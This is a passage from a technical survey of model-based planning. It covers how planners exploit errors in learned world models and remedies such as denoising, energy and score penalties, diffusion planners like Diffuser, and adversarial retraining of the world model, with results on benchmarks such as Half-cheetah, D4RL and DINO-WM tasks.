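The energy also takes the next state as an input. It can therefore penalise an unusual outcome as well as an unusual action.

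### Deep energy estimator networks

The energy comes from a deep energy estimator network, which Saremi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) developed in *Deep Energy Estimator Networks*. Its output is the energy itself, one number, and backpropagation gives the gradient ∇E. Since the score is −∇E, the best denoised version of a noisy input y is y − σ²∇E(y). Training minimises the average squared distance between this and the clean input x:

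‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖²

The loss contains a derivative of the network, so training has to differentiate that derivative, and each update takes more compute. During planning, CEM needs only a forward pass to rank plans, and a gradient planner can get the score from one backward pass.

Another advantage of a network with a single output is that its slopes are always those of one function. An ordinary denoiser gives a separate correction for each input number, and these corrections need not be the slopes of any one function. Following them around a closed loop could then appear to raise the log-probability at every step, which is impossible because the loop ends where it began. Saremi and colleagues trained a network to output the score directly on two-dimensional data and found that it was far from being the gradient of any function. This may matter little in practice, since Alain and Bengio got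 much better results from denoisers without this guarantee.

On the pretrained Half-cheetah models, CEM with the energy penalty achieved an average return of 13,052, with a standard deviation of 2,814. This was 85 points more than with the denoising penalty, a difference far too small to show that the energy penalty is better. Like the denoising penalty, the energy penalty did not help on Cartpole or on two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher.

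The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the agent learned from scratch. Boney, Kannala and Ilin used CEM throughout, and the energy penalty gave the best early results on both Half-cheetah and Ant. The agent performed well on Half-cheetah after about 17 minutes of simulated experience and walked reasonably well in Ant after little more than three minutes. But its performance was sensitive to the noise level, α and the number of training passes. To keep the networks from overfitting to the small early dataset, the researchers had to add random exploration at the start on Half-cheetah and shorten training later.

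### Whether planners exploit the penalty too

The denoiser that supplies the penalty is a neural network with its own errors, so a planner might find a plan that the world model overrates and the denoiser fails to penalize. Boney and colleagues raise this objection but argue that planning will not exploit the denoiser's errors because, unlike most density models, a denoiser explicitly learns the gradient of the log-probability.

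This answer is somewhat persuasive for a planner that uses the residual only as a direction, because such a planner has no familiarity score to inflate. But both of their own planners minimised the squared residual, an ordinary network output. Adam differentiated it, and CEM used it to rank plans.

Planning can exploit a denoiser's errors even when the denoiser supplies only a direction. If the denoiser wrongly returns an unfamiliar window unchanged, nothing pulls the plan back toward the data, and the plan is optimized for predicted return alone. A denoiser trained with little noise sees only inputs close to the data. With a noise level of 0.2 and the 25 numbers of a Half-cheetah state-action pair, the noisy inputs lie about 1.0 away from the clean ones, and training does not determine the denoiser's output much further out. Alain and Bengio found that a poorly trained denoiser can have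 false peaks of probability far from the data. More noise covers more of the space but blurs the density. Later methods reduce this conflict by training on many noise levels.

An adversarial plan must exploit errors in both networks at once, which is harder than exploiting errors in one. But both learn from the same data, so they are likely to be unreliable in the same places.

The experiments suggest that the penalty works better than its theory would justify. On the reactor, 10,000 iterations of Adam over 900 valve settings did not produce a plan that fooled both networks. In plots from the Half-cheetah runs, the penalty was high where the model's predictions were wrong. But these systems have only 10 to 111 measurements, while a latent state can have tens of thousands of numbers.

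*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) plans without a world model by changing a whole latent trajectory to lower a learned energy, which is low for feasible trajectories that reach the goal. Following the energy's gradient alone could push the states to feature values that no real observation produces, so the method needs a second network that maps the states back after every step. Training became unstable and plans got worse when this network was removed. The full planner solved 95% of a set of tasks in which a robot arm moves a cube, compared with 68% for the best earlier method.

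Vélez García and colleagues also run the same gradient search during training, so the energy learns from the kinds of trajectories the search produces. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) uses a related defence for reasoning problems. Its training raises the energy of trajectories found by the planner relative to correct ones. The denoising penalty is instead trained on inputs with random noise, which, as with adversarial images, rarely resembles what an optimizer finds.

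### Whether the penalty suppresses exploration

An agent that learns from its own experience needs to try unfamiliar actions, but the penalty discourages them. The agent then collects data close to what it already has, so neither the model nor the penalty learns about anything else. In the experiments with the denoising penalty, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes, and the unpenalized ensemble eventually performed better. Planning with the energy penalty also fell behind later in training on Half-cheetah.

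Lack of exploration probably explains part of the gap. When Boney and colleagues added random noise to the planned actions, the agent's final performance improved greatly. The rest may come from the world model, since the penalized agents used a single network and the competing method used an ensemble.

The same quantity can also guide exploration. Two of the same researchers, Di Palo and Valpola, had earlier trained an autoencoder without added noise to reproduce windows of ten steps (*Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, 2018). For control, they looked for plans with a low reconstruction error, and for exploration, plans whose error was at least 1.2 to 1.5 times the average. They then retrained the world model on the new data and compared it with a model trained on random exploration.

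| System | Prediction error, random exploration | Prediction error, guided exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial process | 44.8 | 26.2 |
| Drone | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The improvement is large for the industrial process, but for the four-legged robot it is well within the variation between runs. An agent can therefore alternate between seeking unfamiliar plans when collecting data and avoiding them when performing a task, which largely answers the objection.

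This solution isn't available when the dataset is fixed, as it is for DINO-WM, so the penalty can still exclude good plans. In PointMaze, for example, a deliberate route may look unlike the random training data even where the model predicts it correctly. Short windows reduce this problem because the route may still consist of familiar pieces.

### Penalties in latent world models

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, brought the idea to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few random variables and reconstructs it, on the encoded training images. CEM then minimises

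C = ‖s_H − g‖² + w Σₜ ‖V(sₜ) − sₜ‖²

where V is the autoencoder, w is the weight of the penalty and both distances are averaged over the features. The tasks were pushing small particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. Jing and Boularias deliberately used small datasets, with only 100 short trajectories for the particles and the cloth, to make the world model imperfect.

The penalty brought the final arrangement closer to the goal on all three tasks, reducing the average distance by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. However, each average covers only five scenes, and the figure for each task is the best of four penalty weights, apparently tested on the same scenes. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. On the cloth task, the distance rose from 5.4 to 8.2 and then fell to 6.1 as the weight increased,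 which looks more like noise than a real effect. But 11 of the 12 combinations of task and weight beat planning without the penalty, so some benefit is likely.

The autoencoder in this system checks each predicted state separately and doesn't take the actions as input. A rollout can therefore pass the check if each state looks ordinary, even when the robot couldn't get from one to the next. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a denoiser on latent features, similarly warns that the denoiser's score describes a smoothed distribution of past features, not the world model's transitions. That distribution also shifts whenever the world model changes during training.

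Denoisers can also replace the explicit model of motion. *Landing with the Score* (2025) optimises directly over the set of possible trajectories, using a denoiser trained on examples to stay close to that set. In one demonstration, the method finds a path for a simple car model to track a given reference.

In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, the energy has two terms that measure only how well the predicted end of the plan matches the goal, one in latent features and the other in quantities decoded from them. The paper states that neither term keeps plans near the data. Its planner instead starts from the output of a network trained on recorded actions, runs ten iterations of a gradient method and clips the actions to the allowed range. Over four tasks, it succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for CEM. The decoder term and the starting plan both changed in this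 comparison, so it gives little evidence about the effect of either one alone.

Tian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on familiarity. They took problems that CEM had solved at some point in its search and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that had become adversarial. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where 50% is chance. Among the novelty scores computed from the predicted states, including Jing and Boularias's, the best reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. The planner had already steered the prediction to a realistic final state. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

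These scores were used to evaluate finished plans, but a penalty applies during the search and only has to shift the ranking of candidate plans. Disagreement among five predictors is another common sign of unfamiliar inputs, and penalizing it raised CEM's success rate on Wall from 39% to 61%.

But familiar inputs don't guarantee correct predictions. On Wall, the faulty position labels made the model underestimate the effect of ordinary actions too, so even a perfect measure of familiarity would accept some plans whose outcomes the model mispredicts. When Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range of the training data, the adversarial rate on Wall fell only from 52% to 37%. On Cube it stayed at 16%, because the planner combined in-range actions into sequences the model mispredicted.

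## Distance to data, score functions and diffusion planners

A penalty on unfamiliar plans can be nearly correct everywhere and still mislead a gradient planner, because the planner uses the penalty's slope, not its value. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an error of α cos(ωx), a ripple like the one in the earlier example of inaccurate derivatives. The error never exceeds α, but its slope can reach αω, so Adam could get stuck in any of the ripples, while CEM would hardly be affected.

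Training a network to output accurate values keeps α small but does not constrain ω. Suh and colleagues therefore train a network to output the slope, or score function, directly. Boney, Kannala and Ilin had earlier switched from a denoiser's slopes to an energy because CEM needs values to rank plans.

### Smoothed distance to data

The penalty starts from a simple idea, the distance to the nearest training example. Let x be a state-action pair and x₁ to x_N the pairs in the training data. Half the squared distance from x to the nearest of them is

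d(x)² = minᵢ ½‖x − xᵢ‖²

This function has kinks where the nearest example changes, so Suh and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth version:

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) + C

The constant C only keeps the result positive. As σ shrinks to zero, the smoothed distance approaches the ordinary one.

It is also a scaled negative log-likelihood. If we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the data, the density of the noisy data is an average of N bell curves, one around each example. Taking the logarithm of that average and multiplying by −σ² gives

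−σ² log p_σ(x) = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) + σ² log N + (n/2) σ² log(2πσ²)

where n is the number of components of x. The last two terms don't depend on x, so moving towards the data and raising the log-likelihood of the noisy data are the same thing.

Differentiating the smoothed distance gives

∇d_σ(x)² = x − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where the weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) and add up to one. The weighted average is the output of the best possible denoiser, so the slope is the denoising residual with its sign reversed.

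Suh and colleagues prove a property they call data stability. If a planner starts at a random point and minimises the smoothed distance by gradient descent, with a suitable step size and with σ falling to zero, it almost surely ends on a training example. The slope is zero only where x equals the weighted average of the training examples, and as σ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest one. A point equally far from several examples can also have zero slope, but it is a maximum or a saddle point, where gradient descent almost never stops.

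Lowering σ is essential. In the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle three metres to either side, the smoothed distance has a single minimum, at the obstacle, when σ is three metres or more. When σ is 2.5 metres, there are two minima, one on each side, about 2.5 metres from the obstacle. When σ is one metre, the minima are almost exactly where the drivers went.

Ensemble disagreement does not guarantee data stability. For example, two networks can make the same prediction at a point far from the data, which makes their disagreement zero there and creates a false minimum. However, data stability holds only for the exact distance and only when there is no reward. A learned score network has errors, and a reward pulls the plan away from the data.

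### A bound on the model's error

The distance to the data also limits how wrong the model can be. Let e(x) be the size of the model's prediction error at x, and suppose it has Lipschitz constant L, which means that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. If x_c is the training example nearest to x, then

e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + L‖x − x_c‖

The error at x_c is known, because the data contains the true outcome there. To use the smoothed distance instead, write ‖x − x_c‖ as √2 × √(½‖x − x_c‖²). The smoothed minimum of N numbers lies at most σ² log N below the true minimum, so with C set to zero

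e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + √2 L √(d_σ(x)² + σ² log N)

In their main text, Suh and colleagues print the factor as √(2L). This is a misprint, since their proof gives √2 · L. The printed factor can also make the bound too small. Suppose L = 8 and the nearest example is at distance 1 and has no error. The error at x can then be as large as 8, but with σ near zero the printed factor gives a bound of only √16 × √½, or about 2.8.

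Smoothing makes the bound loose. With a million examples and σ = 0.1, the term σ² log N can add about 0.53L even at a training example.

The greater difficulty is that L depends on the model's error where nobody has measured it. Suh and colleagues suggest dividing the difference in error between pairs of training examples by the distance between them, then using the largest ratios to estimate L with a confidence bound. This works only if the error changes no faster away from the data than within it.

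One of their test environments violates that condition. An agent moves across a plane, and each action is added to its position, except in a circular pit where it cannot move. The training data contains nothing from the pit. A model that adds the action to the position is exactly right on every example, so all the ratios are zero, and the estimate of L is therefore zero too. Inside the pit, the model is wrong by the full length of the action.

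The bound also covers only one prediction, not the errors that build up over a rollout.

### Score-Guided Planning

Score-Guided Planning, the method that Suh and colleagues build on these ideas, works as follows:

1. Train a world model on the recorded transitions.
2. Train a score network on the recorded state-action pairs. Add noise of level σ to a pair, and train the network to output the direction back to the clean pair, divided by σ². The network takes σ as an input, so it can learn many noise levels at once.
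3. Roll the current plan out through the world model.
4. Compute the gradient of Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + βσ² Σₜ log p_σ(sₜ, aₜ) with respect to every action, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty.
5. Update the actions with Adam, lower σ on a fixed schedule, and return to step 3.

In step 4, the score network gives the gradient of the penalty at each predicted state-action pair, and backpropagation through the world model carries this gradient back to the actions. The planner treats the score as a constant, whereas Boney and colleagues differentiated through their denoiser.

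High noise levels give the planner a direction when it is far from the data, and low levels bring it close to actual examples. In the pit environment, a score network trained with too little noise was inaccurate away from the data, and one trained with too much noise pointed towards the centre of the data, where the pit was.

The first experiment was to swing up a pole on a cart with a 60-step plan. The training data was a million random samples from a limited region of states. Without a penalty, the planned trajectory left this region and the swing-up failed. With the score penalty, the trajectory stayed inside the region and the swing-up succeeded.

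Suh and colleagues also tried penalising the disagreement among six models. Adam improved the plan faster than CEM, but CEM eventually found a better one with only ten samples per iteration. The researchers had not expected this and attribute it to local minima in the disagreement, which CEM's random samples can escape. Both planners minimised the same penalty, so the result supports the argument that a penalty's values can be useful even when its gradients are poor.

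A more direct test would compare the score network with a network that outputs the smoothed distance itself. They tried this, but each training example required a pass through the whole dataset, and they could not train the distance network well in a reasonable time.

On D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets where 100 is roughly an expert's score, the planner used a horizon of five and replanned after every action. It scored higher than MOPO, which trains a policy with a penalty on ensemble disagreement, on seven of nine locomotion datasets, and higher than plain imitation of the recorded actions on seven of the nine. On the six datasets of medium or better quality, Score-Guided Planning averaged 69.5, imitation 64.3 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO differs in more than its penalty, so this comparison is only weak evidence about slopes. On the medium-quality dataset for a walking robot, the planner scored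 36.2 and imitation 75.3.

The pixel experiment separates adversarial plans from failed searches more clearly. The state is a 32 by 32 image with a dot for the robot. Each action is also a 32 by 32 image, which the environment converts to a two-dimensional movement by averaging the pixels. A 15-step plan therefore contains 15,360 numbers.

| Planner | Cost of the plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
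| Adam, score penalty | 88 | 125 |
| Adam, ensemble penalty | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| CEM, ensemble penalty | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, Adam found an adversarial plan, with a predicted cost near zero and a very high true cost. The cost function computes the robot's position as a weighted average over the image, and the plan exploited this by making the model predict unrealistic images. The score penalty reduced the model-simulator gap from about 1,860 to 37. With the ensemble penalty, the searches failed because neither planner found a plan with even a low predicted cost.

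CEM also did worse than Adam here, as we would expect with 15,360 numbers to choose, although it did better on cart-pole. But the task is easier than its size suggests, because those numbers encode only 15 two-dimensional movements.

The last experiment used a real robot that pushed a box. Suh and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations (only 750 transitions) and represented the state as the positions of the pusher and five markers on the box. The markers keep fixed distances from one another, but the world model does not enforce this. In unpenalised rollouts the predicted markers drifted into impossible arrangements, while the score penalty kept them consistent. Over five trials for each of three goals, the average true cost was between 7.7 and 9.1 with the penalty and between 36 and 61 without it.

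The method is slow, taking one to two seconds per planning iteration. Like the denoising penalty, it can rule out good plans that don't resemble the data, but it can still join parts of different demonstrations. Given one set of demonstrations from the bottom left to the top right and another from the top left to the bottom right, it planned a path from the bottom left to the bottom right.

### An uncertainty cost for a driving policy

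Disagreement between models can still work well as a penalty for gradient descent. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) used it in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* to train a driving policy from 45 minutes of highway recordings containing 5,596 car trajectories. They trained a world model on these recordings to predict an image of the surrounding traffic, along with the car's position and speed.

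They trained the policy by backpropagation through rollouts of this model, as a gradient planner does, except that the gradients changed the policy's weights instead of individual actions. The driving cost penalised closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings. To it they added an uncertainty cost:

U = Σⱼ Varₖ[fₖ(s, a)ⱼ]

Here fₖ is the world model with the k-th random set of its hidden units switched off (dropout), and j indexes the numbers in the prediction. When the input resembles the training data, switching off different units changes the prediction little, so U is small.

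Without the uncertainty cost, the policy reached a predicted driving cost of 0.05 but never completed the road segment. It crashed or left the road after 15 metres on average. With the uncertainty cost, the predicted driving cost was higher, at 0.13, but the policy succeeded 73.5% of the time and travelled 169 metres on average. The uncertainty was 1,081 for the policy without the uncertainty cost and 0.4 for the policy with it. A car that kept its speed and direction succeeded 16% of the time, which was better than the policy that optimised the predicted driving cost alone.

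This is one of the clearest cases of exploitation in a learned model, and a penalty based on disagreement prevented most of it. That is some evidence against the claim that such penalties have bad gradients. Policy training may tolerate bad gradients better than planning does, because averaging gradients over many starting situations smooths out local minima that could trap a single plan. The simulated traffic was also limited, since the other cars repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the controlled car.

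### Diffuser

A planner can also learn the probability of whole trajectories instead of using a separate world model. Diffuser, proposed by Janner and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic sample through many small denoising steps. Each sample is a table whose columns hold the state and action at successive time steps. The model denoises all the columns together rather than predicting the future one state at a time.

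To plan for high reward, Diffuser also needs a guide, a second network J that predicts the total reward of a noisy trajectory. Planning then goes as follows:

1. Fill the table with random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute μ, a slightly less noisy version of the table.
3. Shift μ in the direction of higher predicted reward, to μ + αv∇J(μ), where v is the noise variance at this stage and α is the guidance scale.
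4. Add a little random noise, and overwrite the first state with the agent's current state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.
6. Execute the first action, observe the new state, and plan again.

With a guidance scale of 1, this approximately samples from the distribution

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(J(τ))

where τ is a trajectory and p is the distribution of the training data. Its logarithm is log p(τ) + J(τ), the predicted reward plus a term for familiarity, so Diffuser makes the same trade-off as the penalties of Boney and Suh. Suh and colleagues show that the remaining difference resembles collocation. Score-Guided Planning computes every state by a rollout, while Diffuser treats the states as free variables and only makes transitions that break the learned dynamics improbable.

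To reach a goal, Diffuser needs no guide. It fixes the first and last states during denoising and fills in the rest, as image models fill in a missing part of a picture. On three mazes it averaged 119.5, on a scale where a reference controller scores 100. MPPI averaged 16.2 even though it used the true equations of motion, so its low score came from poor search rather than model error.

Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as an ordinary world model inside MPPI, where it performed no better than random behaviour. They conclude that Diffuser works well because it combines the model with the planner, not because its predictions are more accurate.

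On the six D4RL datasets mentioned above, Diffuser averaged 82.6, ahead of Score-Guided Planning on four of them.

### Whether the guide can be exploited

The guide is a neural network, and step 3 changes the guide's input along its gradient to raise its output, as an adversarial attack does to a classifier. The diffusion model pulls the trajectory back towards the data after each shift, but with a large guidance scale the shifts can outweigh this correction. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* describes this as a trade-off between following the guide and keeping the trajectory realistic.

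The guide can also be wrong in a way that more training does not fix. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that sampling from p̃ requires the gradient of

log E[exp(J(τ)) | y]

where y is the noisy trajectory and the average covers all the clean trajectories that could have produced it. The usual training method instead teaches the guide E[J(τ) | y], the plain average. Suppose a noisy trajectory comes from a plan with return 4 with probability w, and otherwise from one with return 0. The plain average is 4w, so its slope in w is always 4. The correct slope is about 35 when w is 1% and about 1.9 when w is 50%. The trained guide therefore pulls too weakly towards a rare good plan and too strongly once the plan is likely.

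Lee and Choi argue that, for some noisy trajectories, the error in the gradient grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of components in the trajectory. Their proposition assumes only that the return is not constant, which is not enough to guarantee this growth. If the trajectories follow a normal distribution and the return is a linear function of them, the two gradients are identical in any dimension. The gradients do differ in cases like the earlier example, but how the error grows depends on the task.

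One response is to sample plans without guidance and use the guide only to choose among them. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that this can work better than guided sampling. But selection brings back the optimizer's curse, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score from a learned value network.

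A stress test in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed the curse without using the value network's gradient. The test sampled 500 candidates at a time in a maze, and the value network could then select plans that went through walls or left the maze.

The proposed remedy, SAGE, uses a world model to check candidate plans. It encodes the states in each plan and measures how far each encoded state is from the world model's prediction, given the previous state and action. SAGE averages this disagreement, the same kind that collocation minimises, over the first ten steps. It discards the 20% of candidates with the highest average and subtracts a small multiple of each remaining candidate's average from its value.

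The average score over 18 tasks rose from 95.6 to 97.7, a gain of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8). The largest gain was in a simulated kitchen, from 81.8 to 85.6. Either impossible plans were not the main problem on these benchmarks, or the check misses many of them. The check detected recorded trajectories whose actions the researchers had shuffled, scoring at least 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But shuffled actions are random errors, which should be easier to detect than errors a planner has selected for.

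*Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* also brings back a world model, but during sampling. It adds the gradient of a learned transition model to the gradient of the reward at each denoising step.

By contrast, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that stronger guidance reliably improved performance across tasks with fixed datasets. Their method can work without a learned value function, in which case the planner has no separate value network to exploit. This suggests that strong guidance is not harmful in itself and that its effect depends largely on its source.

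### Impossible plans without a reward guide

Diffusion planners also produce impossible plans without a reward guide. When Lee and Choi gave Diffuser only a start and a goal in a maze, some of its plans still went through walls, more often in the larger maze. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes a similar failure when the user adds an intermediate goal at planning time. The model has learned from trajectories with fixed start and end states, and its paths through the added point are often roundabout or impossible. These plans count as adversarial because they look successful but fail, though they come from gaps in the trajectory model rather than a search for high predicted reward.

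To keep plans near the data, Lee and Choi look up the training trajectories most similar to the current plan after each denoising step. They add noise to these neighbours to match the plan's noise level, find the few directions in which they mainly differ, and remove the part of the plan that lies outside those directions. This raised Diffuser's average score from 119.5 to 136.3 on the mazes and from 13.3 to 34.2 on AntMaze. It also raised the average score of a two-level planner on AntMaze from 55.3 to 86.7. The upper level of that planner had often placed subgoals behind walls.

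To make plans longer than any training trajectory, some planners join short overlapping segments and average the denoising directions where two segments meet. If the segments pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the resulting plan can run into it, as the mean of CEM's elites can. In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that only 15% to 60% of the plans from one such planner, CompDiffuser, avoided the walls of a giant AntMaze, depending on the task.

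Their solution guides the sampling with a reconstruction error. They take the model's current prediction of the clean plan, add noise to it, denoise it, and measure how far the result is from that prediction. A second term penalises differences between neighbouring segments where they overlap.

In the driving example, the squared residual that Boney and colleagues used was zero at the obstacle, and the added noise fixes this flaw. Noise of one metre shifts a position at the obstacle slightly to one side, and the denoiser then moves it most of the way to the drivers on that side. The squared error now averages about 6.7 at the obstacle and about 0.04 where the drivers went.

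In the giant AntMaze, success rose from 67% with CompDiffuser to 89%. Without replanning, it rose from 29% to 69%. The reconstruction error accounted for most of the improvement. The gains were smaller when the planner worked from camera images in a 16-dimensional latent space. Success then rose from 55% to 63% in the medium maze and from 15% to 18% in the large one.

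## The view that the model should be retrained

A penalty or a diffusion model limits which plans the search can choose but does not correct the world model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues retrain the model instead. They argue that gradient-based planning uses the model in ways it was not trained for. The planner relies on the model's derivatives and tries action sequences outside the training data. But the training loss depends only on the predictions for recorded examples, so it does nothing to make the derivatives useful.

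### Noise on the actions

Henaff and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with moves on a grid. They represented each move by four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for north. To use gradients, their planner allowed mixtures such as 0.6 north and 0.4 east during the search and rounded them to real moves at the end. The model had been trained only on pure moves, so its predictions for mixtures could be anything. To fix this, they added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) to the four numbers during training and kept the original outcome as the target.

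The paper illustrates the effect with a one-step problem. The state s is a number between −2 and 2, the action +1 earns a reward of s³, and the action −1 earns −s³. Two small networks learned to predict the reward, one trained with noise on the action and one without. Both made similar predictions at −1 and +1. Between these values, the predictions of the network trained without noise had several local minima and maxima, while the other network's predicted reward rose steadily from the worse action to the better one.

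A short calculation explains the difference. With squared error, the best prediction for a noisy action a is the average reward of the clean actions that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Here that average is

r(s, a) = s³ tanh(a/σ²)

When s is positive, this average rises steadily from about −s³ to about s³, so there is no false peak for an optimizer to find. The best denoiser computes the same kind of average, so the model in effect replaces an unfamiliar action with familiar ones nearby. The slope can still be too small to be useful. With σ = 0.25, the ideal curve is almost a step, and its slope at a = −0.5 is only about 0.000007 s³. A real network usually rounds off such a step, which gives the planner a slope to follow.

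On 8 by 8 grids with obstacles, the gradient planner reached the goal in 94.0% of 500 trials when the model was trained with noise and in 25.6% when it was trained without noise. On 16 by 16 grids, it succeeded in 66.4% of trials with the noise-trained model and 7.8% with the other. The plans from the model trained without noise did not resemble any recorded move, but the model predicted a large reward for them. Henaff and colleagues compared these plans to adversarial examples.

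Keeping the old target was harmless on the grid because a mixture of north and east has no true outcome. But pushing a block slightly harder changes the true outcome, so the old target is wrong there.

### Training on the planner's own plans

Agrawal and colleagues propose two ways to retrain a world model. The first, Online World Modeling, collects new data from the planner:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as the start and the goal.
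2. Plan between them by gradient descent in the current model.
3. Carry out the plan in a simulator and encode the images that result.
4. Add the actions and the encoded states to the training data, and train the model on them.
5. Repeat with another recorded trajectory.

If a plan exploits an error in the model, the model trains on what the plan really does. This resembles DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning method in which a learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches. Here the simulator replaces the expert and supplies the plan's real outcome.

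The simulator also accounts for most of the method's computing time. Simulating 25 steps took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds, depending on the task, while the world model took 0.03 seconds. Retraining also changes which plans the planner finds, and the new plans may exploit different errors.

### Training on worst-case changes

The second method, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. The objective is

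min over θ of E[ max ‖f(sₜ + δₛ, aₜ + δₐ) − sₜ₊₁‖² ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training data. The maximum covers all changes δₛ and δₐ whose components are no larger than εₛ and εₐ.

Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so Agrawal and colleagues approximate it with one step of the fast gradient sign method:

1. Draw every component of δₛ and δₐ at random between −ε and ε.
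2. Compute the gradient of the prediction error with respect to δₛ and δₐ.
3. Move each component by 1.25ε in the direction that increases the error, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on the changed inputs, with the recorded sₜ₊₁ as the target.

The random start matters because the gradient is zero wherever the model already predicts the recorded example perfectly. Each update takes two backward passes instead of one. On PointMaze, two-step attacks took 38% longer per epoch and three-step attacks took 68% longer. Both raised the success rate of single plans there from 70% to about 80%, but lowered it on Wall from 34% to 8% and 14%, respectively.

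This training should remove the kind of brittleness that Psenka and colleagues found. In the toy model that predicted x + a + 100y, changing y by up to 0.01 during training causes an error of up to 1, so gradient descent on the weights will shrink the coefficient of y.

### Success before and after retraining

Agrawal and colleagues started from the released DINO-WM models and kept the encoder frozen. The table gives success rates with replanning, in percent, from the December 2025 version of their paper. The rates in brackets are for a single plan carried out without replanning. The gradient planner uses Adam.

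| Task and planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, gradient | 76 (54) | 76 (52) | 92 (82) |
| PushT, CEM | 92 (78) | 92 (90) | 92 (94) |
| PointMaze, gradient | 68 (24) | 88 (14) | 94 (70) |
| PointMaze, CEM | 90 (90) | 96 (62) | 98 (88) |
| Wall, gradient | 80 (10) | 80 (18) | 94 (34) |
| Wall, CEM | 82 (32) | 90 (54) | 94 (30) |

For single CEM plans on Wall, the paper prints the 74% that Zhou and colleagues reported, while the table shows the 32% that Agrawal and colleagues measured themselves.

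Adversarial training improved gradient planning on all three tasks, with and without replanning. Each success rate comes from 50 problems, so the gains with replanning on PushT and Wall are only eight and seven more problems solved. Either gain could be luck on its own, but the gains without replanning are larger.

The method also helped on the other three simulated tasks: Reacher, pushing a rope and pushing small particles. In the rope task, a robot arm pushes a rope into a given shape, and the score is the distance between points on the final rope and on the goal. Adversarial training reduced gradient descent's score from 1.73 to 0.93. For pushing small particles, gradient descent's score fell from 0.30 to 0.24, but CEM's worsened from 0.22 to 0.28.

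Gradient planning with the retrained model matched or beat CEM with the original model on PushT, PointMaze and Wall, in about a tenth of the time. But retraining improved CEM too. When both planners used the adversarially trained model and replanned, CEM did at least as well on all three tasks, so the gradient planner's remaining advantage is speed.

That advantage should grow with the number of action components. In the whole-body movement task, which has many, CEM did worse than gradient descent at the longest horizon. Adversarial training for that task needs only the recordings of people moving, while Online World Modeling would need a way to have those people carry out new plans.

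### Missing data or a rough landscape

The December 2025 version offered two explanations for the failures of gradient planning. Plans may lead the model into unfamiliar states, where its errors compound, or the predicted cost may have so many poor local minima and flat regions that gradient descent gets stuck. The two retraining methods were meant to address one problem each.

Unlike the December version, the 2026 revision concludes that missing data coverage is not the cause. It also adds Reacher, the whole-body task and a comparison with LeWM. The December version compared only the model's one-step errors on recorded and planned trajectories, and the revision also tracks the gap between the model and the simulator during the search. The gradient planner's starting success rates are the same in both versions, while CEM's rate on PointMaze rose from 90% to 92%.

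PushT provides the best evidence for the new conclusion. With the original model, one-step errors were larger on planned trajectories than on recorded ones. After online training, they were smaller on planned trajectories, but the gradient planner still solved 76% of the problems, the same share as before. If unfamiliar plans had been the main obstacle, making the model relatively accurate on them should have raised that share.

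This evidence has two weaknesses. The comparison uses the difference between two errors, and that difference can also change because the model got worse on recorded trajectories. Each one-step prediction also starts from the true state, but a planner relies on whole rollouts, in which errors accumulate.

On PointMaze, training on the planner's own data raised success from 68% to 88%. We would expect missing coverage to matter here, because the original training data contains only random actions. With goals 50 steps away instead of 25, online training raised success from 70% to 96%, compared with 88% for adversarial training. However, online training lowered the success of single gradient plans from 24% to 14%, so the benefit depends on replanning.

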